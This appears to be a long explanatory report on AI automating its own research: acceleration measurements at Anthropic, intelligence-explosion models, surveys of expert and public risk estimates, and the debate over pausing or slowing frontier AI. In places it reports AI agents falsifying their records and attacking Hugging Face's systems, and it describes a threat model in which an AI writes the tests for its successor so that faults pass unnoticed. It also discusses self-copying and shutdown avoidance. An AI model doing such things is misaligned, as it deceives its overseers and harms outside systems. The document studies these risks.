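Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that the figure rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on the index that its own models made the ratings. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, which may differ from its share of the progress if people still make the most important decisions.

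By the formula used earlier for economic growth, even if Claude did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. But Claude also helps people with the other 74%, and the index doesn't count that help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extended the curve and found that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. A few months of data are a poor basis for that forecast, especially if the last tasks are the hardest to automate.

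Counts of code are even less informative. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. In a July note, METR (2026) gave reasons to discount such numbers. AI may use more than twice as much code as a person for the same function, and researchers may produce some of it simply because working with AI is fun. Speed can also mislead. People surveyed by METR (2026) about their use of AI tools typically said they worked three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times.

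OpenAI said in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. But people had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam saw OpenAI's data as a reason for doubt. He argued, in a guest post that the economist Noah Smith summarised on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. Naam also argued that further progress would require exponentially more computing power and money, and he saw no sign yet of faster progress.

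Naam's reading fairly describes autonomous research at OpenAI, but it is less informative about how much AI speeds up the people who still step in. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent's day of work gains a great deal. His claim that progress had not sped up has also looked weaker since November, when outsiders published measurements that included unreleased models.

### METR's report on Anthropic

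METR, the non-profit that helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 of its staff and published a report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main measurement was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This was measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

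METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

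The 80% is much less certain than the acceleration. Even with training compute ruled out as the cause, better ideas from people could explain the acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos, an early 2026 model, to human research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration across the industry on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like that can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop.

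In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a far higher figure, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company could be moving only twice as fast, since an engineer who finishes the code in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

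METR also warned that the index covers tasks a computer can grade easily, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. It also said that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't check much of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that publishing the evidence would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a sensible reason to keep some details secret, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement.

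There are some reasons to trust METR's finding. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Some people close to METR's investigators also hadn't expected the result. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who studied the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

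### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Anthropic could be moving twice as fast without being in the model's faster case, because its computing power and spending have kept growing alongside its use of AI. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI makes progress speed up even though people add no more staff or training compute. This requires a 1% improvement in algorithms to raise the rate at which researchers find further improvements by more than 1%. Better algorithms raise that rate partly by making AI a better researcher, but diminishing returns lower it.

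From existing data, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents was about 9%, so *b* in the simple model was still larger than *a*. They thought the gain was rising, so that could soon change. The 9% depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and those reports may be too high for the reasons in METR's survey. But the estimate also predates METR's report on Anthropic, and no outsider knows what the figure would be for the company's unreleased models.

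The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion. According to Smith's summary, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress took more research spending than the last. They also estimated their own model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is good evidence that *b* is above zero, which nearly everyone accepts, but weaker evidence about whether *b* exceeds *a* when AI does the research, because people did most of it in the past.

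Chan and colleagues considered that future in a paper published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research. The paper estimates that if AI matched the best of them, a leading company's existing computers could support the equivalent of at least several million researchers.

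The paper calls the return on research effort *r*, which corresponds roughly to *a*/*b* in the simple model. Progress speeds itself up if *r* is above 1. According to Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from the history of three areas of AI research. The faster case in the table has a ratio of 1.6. If AI did all the research and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

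The paper's estimate is for full automation, so it doesn't contradict the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues found for AI as it is now. The main weakness of the higher estimate is that computing power grew enormously during the years it is based on. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips to experiment with, and *r* would be lower if AI researchers multiplied while the chips did not. The authors accept that an explosion is uncertain and that hardware, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could prevent it, as InfoCom reported in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They signed in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers.

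METR saw no limit that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but said its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. More measurements may not end the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks the last few human tasks are the essential ones can see AI take over 90% of the tasks and still expect progress to level off.

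### Supervising research at machine speed

AI research could outrun human oversight long before *a* exceeds *b*, by producing new models faster than people can examine them. METR's study took about 11 weeks, and Anthropic finished training at least one more model during that time. If a year's progress at today's pace took five weeks, the same study would span about two years' worth of progress.

Companies could use AI to help with the checking, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. But an AI that designs its own successor may also write the tests for it, so a fault in the first model could pass unnoticed to the second. Nobody has shown this happening across generations of frontier models. The agents that falsified their records in July 2026 are a reason to take the possibility seriously, particularly since OpenAI missed the attack while human researchers were still in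 charge.

Chan and colleagues warn that people may have little or no oversight of fully automated research. They want governments to place auditors inside frontier companies and require the companies to report how much research AI does, how fast capabilities are growing and whether AI makes high-stakes research decisions. They also suggest keeping automated research on isolated networks, with a way to shut down dangerous experiments. A company would have reason to resist such measures, because a small lead might become decisive if its AI improved faster than its rivals'. METR could do its study only because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic decided what the public could read.

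### Does an explosion matter as much as both sides think?

Noah Smith thinks slowing AI development would only delay an explosion of self-improvement. If AI can start one once it is good enough, he reasons, it will eventually become good enough, and halving the pace would only move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. A complete halt would prevent it, but Smith doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He also doesn't expect alignment research to keep up with an explosion, so he sees little point in giving researchers a few more years.

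Smith also doubts that an intelligence explosion would be much more dangerous than progress without one. Within about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. At this rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields fairly soon anyway. The economic effects of an explosion and of steady progress might also be hard to tell apart, because businesses often rush to adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough, even if it has improved smoothly.

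In arguing about delay, Smith assumes that people can slow AI only until the explosion starts. But the automated researchers would still run in data centres that companies own and governments can inspect, so people could cap the computing power available for automated research or require human approval before each new generation. Under Ord's result, any rule that kept a minimum time between generations, such as the proposed waiting periods for new models, would rule out the near-vertical growth that Smith thinks nobody could manage. The rule would work only if every leading developer followed it, which is a serious political problem but a different one from the impossibility Smith describes.

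A few years could also help more than he allows, because researchers would have time for many more investigations like the one into the Hugging Face attack.

Smith is right that the absence of an explosion would not make AI safe. Steady progress could still produce a system that nobody can control. But the size of each step affects how much people can learn from the one before. Tests of one model are a fair guide to how the next will behave if it is only slightly more capable, but hardly any guide if AI goes through ten doublings between safety reviews.

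## How do researchers and the public divide?

Researchers have polled one another about the dangers of intelligent machines for more than fifty years. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues about the risk that such machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe that poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own, which 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013. On average, respondents gave a 52% chance that human-level AI would turn out well for humanity, 17% that its effect would be roughly neutral, 13% that it would turn out badly and 18% that it would cause an existential catastrophe.

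People who had attended AGI conferences put the chance of catastrophe at 24%, while the most-cited AI researchers put it at 8%. The conference attendees were also more likely to reply (65% against 29%), so the overall figure of 18% depended heavily on who answered.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and reported them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst.

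Of the researchers who answered, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

In one version of a separate question, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

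AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the group wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses and that about 10% replied. The median answer to the extinction question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, compared with 2047 in the previous round.

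These answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they can't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or any other event of 2026. The sample also probably includes too few people from the frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. Including more of them could shift the result in either direction, because they know the newest models best but also have money and careers at stake.

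Researchers who worry about catastrophe don't necessarily want to slow AI down. In the 2024 round, 34% of researchers said faster global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower progress. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. They agreed more about safety research, which 72% wanted to increase.

More of the researchers worried about everyday dangers than about a machine takeover. Among them, 83% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cited a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, unprompted, as their main concern. A person who fully believed in a 10% chance of extinction would probably mention it first, so the low figure may mean that many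 researchers are not firmly convinced of the probabilities they state. Still, it is consistent to give extinction a 10% chance and spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

More recent evidence comes from much smaller samples. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, conducted in the first nine days of October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 49% expected AI's long-term effect to be good and 29% expected it to be bad. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 40% would be more than nine percentage points.

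*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Respondents to the much larger 2023 survey were less sure that such automation would transform the world quickly. The median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years.

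### What forecasters disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

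| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about the events leading up to a catastrophe. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

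The institute had earlier tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them read, argue and forecast for eight weeks in 2023. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the first figure still more than 150 times the second.

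Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that misunderstanding explained the gap, since each side had engaged with the other's arguments. The two sides also mostly agreed about the next few years. One of the most useful short-term questions was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but its answer would have closed only a small part of the gap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 showed some related abilities. By the participants' own estimates, though, such evidence should have changed their views only slightly.

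Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most work before 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also much closer than their shorter-term ones. The sceptics gave about a 30% chance, and the concerned group about 40%, that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome in that time. Much of the remaining disagreement came from a difference in outlook. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence before predicting a sudden break. The concerned group thought that a new kind of intelligence was reason enough to expect one. No single experiment is likely to settle this difference, which may be why eight weeks of discussion achieved so little.

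### What the public thinks

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than the people who study it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Among people under 30, 65% called it bad, as did 63% of Democrats. Republicans were almost evenly divided. People were more positive about AI's effect on themselves, which 50% called good and 49% called bad.

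In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A third saw a high risk of human extinction; the share was 40% among Democrats and 24% among Republicans. About the same share of all respondents, 34%, saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

A year earlier, 53% of the 1,770 adults in a Yahoo and YouGov survey said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The difference in wording could account for much of the gap between 53% and 33%, since someone who thinks extinction "somewhat likely" may not call it a "high risk". Fear of extinction probably did not fall that much during a year of alarming news.

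*Common Dreams' The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites several other polls from 2026. In March, Pew reported that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup found in the spring that 71% opposed building AI data centres in their area. Quinnipiac found that only people earning $200,000 or more thought AI did more good than bad in daily life. Three in four respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that autumn said AI companies were not doing enough to keep their products from causing serious harm.

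Pew's figure rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and has barely changed since. The public was therefore already uneasy well before Coxon's resignation and warning. Later in September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted AI development to slow down but not stop. They were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

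For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew also put the same questions to about 1,000 American researchers and practitioners and more than 5,000 adults from the general public. As Portfolio noted, 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public.

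Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought an AI disaster was less likely than experts did. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. According to Portfolio, the public also expected less progress than experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI might assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

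Many Americans therefore seem to dislike AI more than experts do, while expecting it to do less. A likely reason is that people who say AI is bad for society are thinking of jobs, schoolwork, false information and electricity bills, while many experts are thinking of what future systems could do. If so, polls showing that most people think AI is bad are weak evidence for forecasts of human extinction. The experts' optimism also doesn't show that the public is wrong about who will be harmed.

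Attitudes also differ greatly between countries. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cited an Ipsos survey in which 83% of respondents in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population, so the true gap may be smaller.

### Slower, or ahead of other countries?

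Most polls cover safety and competition separately, and people often want both. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, asked Americans to choose, and 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. In the same survey, roughly four in five thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

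In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. It reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach. But it described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter worried mainly about China could easily have chosen it.

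People answered both questions without being told how much of its lead the United States would lose by moving more slowly. Their answers are good evidence that Americans don't want to abandon safety rules to move faster, but weaker evidence of what they would accept if they thought China was about to overtake the United States.

### What named people have said

The best-known probabilities come from individuals. CBS News reported Hubinger's figure, and International Business Times reported Hinton's September 2026 figure. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collected figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Paul Christiano published his in a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*. Joseph Carlsmith's comes from his report on power-seeking AI, and the others come from interviews and public appearances.

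| Person | Date | Stated probability | Outcome | Time span or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith | 2022 | More than 10% (earlier 5%) | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | None stated |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within ten years of building powerful AI |
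| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | A catastrophic outcome | None stated |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI ends humanity | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Within 30 years |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
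| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | 70% (reported) | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Jensen Huang | 2026 | 0% | AI ends the world | By 2030 |

A table like this leaves out people who don't give numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such probabilities, so their doubts don't lower the average. Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic than most of the people listed, also declines to give a percentage, according to International Business Times. Christiano gave no figure when he warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction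 warning* (Chivers, 2026).

### What a p(doom) can mean

A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Nobody can check a p(doom) that way, but it can still show roughly how worried someone is and whether new evidence has changed their mind.

Experts' forecasts of more ordinary events can partly test their judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the probability at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. If the Riemann proof that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 counts as a solution by AI, the first group's forecasts were much better. But experts who are good at predicting what AI can do may not be good at predicting whether it will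 kill anyone.

Much apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Christiano's two figures don't contradict each other, because they are for different events. Definitions of catastrophe vary even more. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* described a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. Their answers don't conflict with the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of at most 1% for the same year, because that estimate is for a catastrophe that would kill some 800 million people.

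The period matters as much as the event. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would grow to about 54% by 2100:

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54.

By the same calculation, someone who puts the risk at 10% for the period to 2100 expects only about a 1.4% risk in the next ten years. The risk is unlikely to be constant, since it might peak when companies first build superintelligence and then fall. Even so, two people who both say 10%, but over different periods, may disagree greatly about how urgent the problem is.

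Some figures also depend on a condition that headlines often omit. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If he thought a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall probability would be 40%.

Another misunderstanding involved *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. It originally reported a result as though the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panel members had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described the state of AI. Someone could also answer 23% if they were certain that the evidence would be ambiguous and split the panel. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected.

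#### Wording and who responds

Small changes in a question's wording can produce inconsistent answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, one random group gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment in any way. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a particular cause probably made a catastrophe easier to imagine.

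Forecasts of dates can vary just as much with how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers put it 17 years away. Other researchers gave the probability that it would arrive by fixed dates, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

Surveys can also mislead if worried people are more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. Grace later defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that people underestimated how robust it was because of misunderstandings. The checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule one out, because nobody knows what the people who didn't reply believe.

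How a survey defines an expert can influence its results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts, sought people with knowledge of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. That is sensible for ranking risks, but people who choose to study a danger are likely to think it serious. AI Impacts instead invited people who had published research on AI, whatever the topic.

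#### Median and mean

Suppose ten people answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean is 15.9%, and the two most worried people account for three quarters of it. If the two who said 5% change their answers to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises only to 16.9%.

Something similar probably happened between AI Impacts' last two surveys. People tend to give round numbers, so a modest change of opinion among respondents near the middle can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about an eighth, so it would be misleading to say that researchers had become twice as worried.

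The median is the middle respondent's answer, so it doesn't reflect how alarmed the most worried people are. The mean is the probability someone would get by picking a respondent at random and adopting that person's view. This is a reason to prefer the mean if all respondents seem equally credible, though a few extreme answers can greatly affect it. Journalists sometimes confuse the two. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 2023 median of 5% a mean, when the mean was more than three times as high.

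#### How easily the numbers move

Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The event lasted about an hour and included a discussion in which Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. The survey used AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, but asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges.

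The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although the estimated mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. Their average rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answer and none raised it.

The audience was already far more worried than AI researchers, as one would expect of people who chose to attend a talk with that title. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk, and some people may have felt they ought to say they were persuaded. The result doesn't show that his argument is right.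 Nor does it show that the newcomers were gullible, since people who know little about a subject should learn more from an hour's discussion than experts do. But people who have barely considered the question may give pollsters opinions that one evening could change.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' original question. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. In 88% of the answers, the most likely cause of a catastrophe was loss of control over AI.

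This agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text probably included surveys of researchers, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also influence the answers when they train models to behave in particular ways. Someone who asks several chatbots might therefore wrongly conclude that experts largely agree.

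More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, so the higher estimates might reflect more accurate information about what AI can do, or simply differences in how models reproduce their sources. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

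## Should frontier AI be sped up, slowed or stopped?

Arguments about the speed of AI development are partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about what a delay would achieve. Companies might use a few extra years to make AI safer, waste them, or lose the lead to a less careful competitor.

### Stopping

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that companies can do it safely, and strong public support. They included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Unlike the pause proposed in the letter, the ban would last until these conditions were met rather than for a set period, and it would apply only to superintelligence.

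A ban on models with certain capabilities is hard to enforce, because a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore restrict the chips and research used to train models. Their book suggests making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They set the limit so low because better training methods let the same chips produce a more capable model each year. They would also stop researchers from publishing more efficient methods, and they think governments must be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by force. The plan depends on inspectors finding the chips, which is plausible for the huge data centres that frontier training needs now, and on all the major powers agreeing, which is much less likely.

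In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Common Dreams reported in another article that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level agency for AI. On 22 November Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027. The bill is stricter than the institute's statement, under which development could resume once researchers knew how to do it safely. In practice the difference may be small, since a later Congress could repeal the ban.

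Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argued that slowing down isn't enough if the driver has no idea where the edge is. The comparison works best if developers learn nothing as they go, but slowing down is reasonable if they learn a little more about what lies ahead from each new model.

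Häggström also wants Anthropic and OpenAI to stop even if nobody else does. In late November several writers debated this policy under the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander opposed it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, disputed his arguments. A company that stopped alone would give up revenue and much of its influence over how others build AI. But if a leading company stopped training because it thought the work was too dangerous, that would be a more convincing warning than any essay. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the policy would make much difference only if the warning led governments or rivals to act.

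### Slowing down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that popularized the word "pacing". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because competition discourages any single company or country from slowing alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

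John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge". Each signatory could see that people at rival companies shared their worry, which makes an agreement easier to propose. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that starting with domestic rules might still be good.

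Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
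2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some such agreements would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous systems. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. Noah Smith, introducing the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* on his blog, mentioned that extra time could also be used to improve security around biological laboratories.

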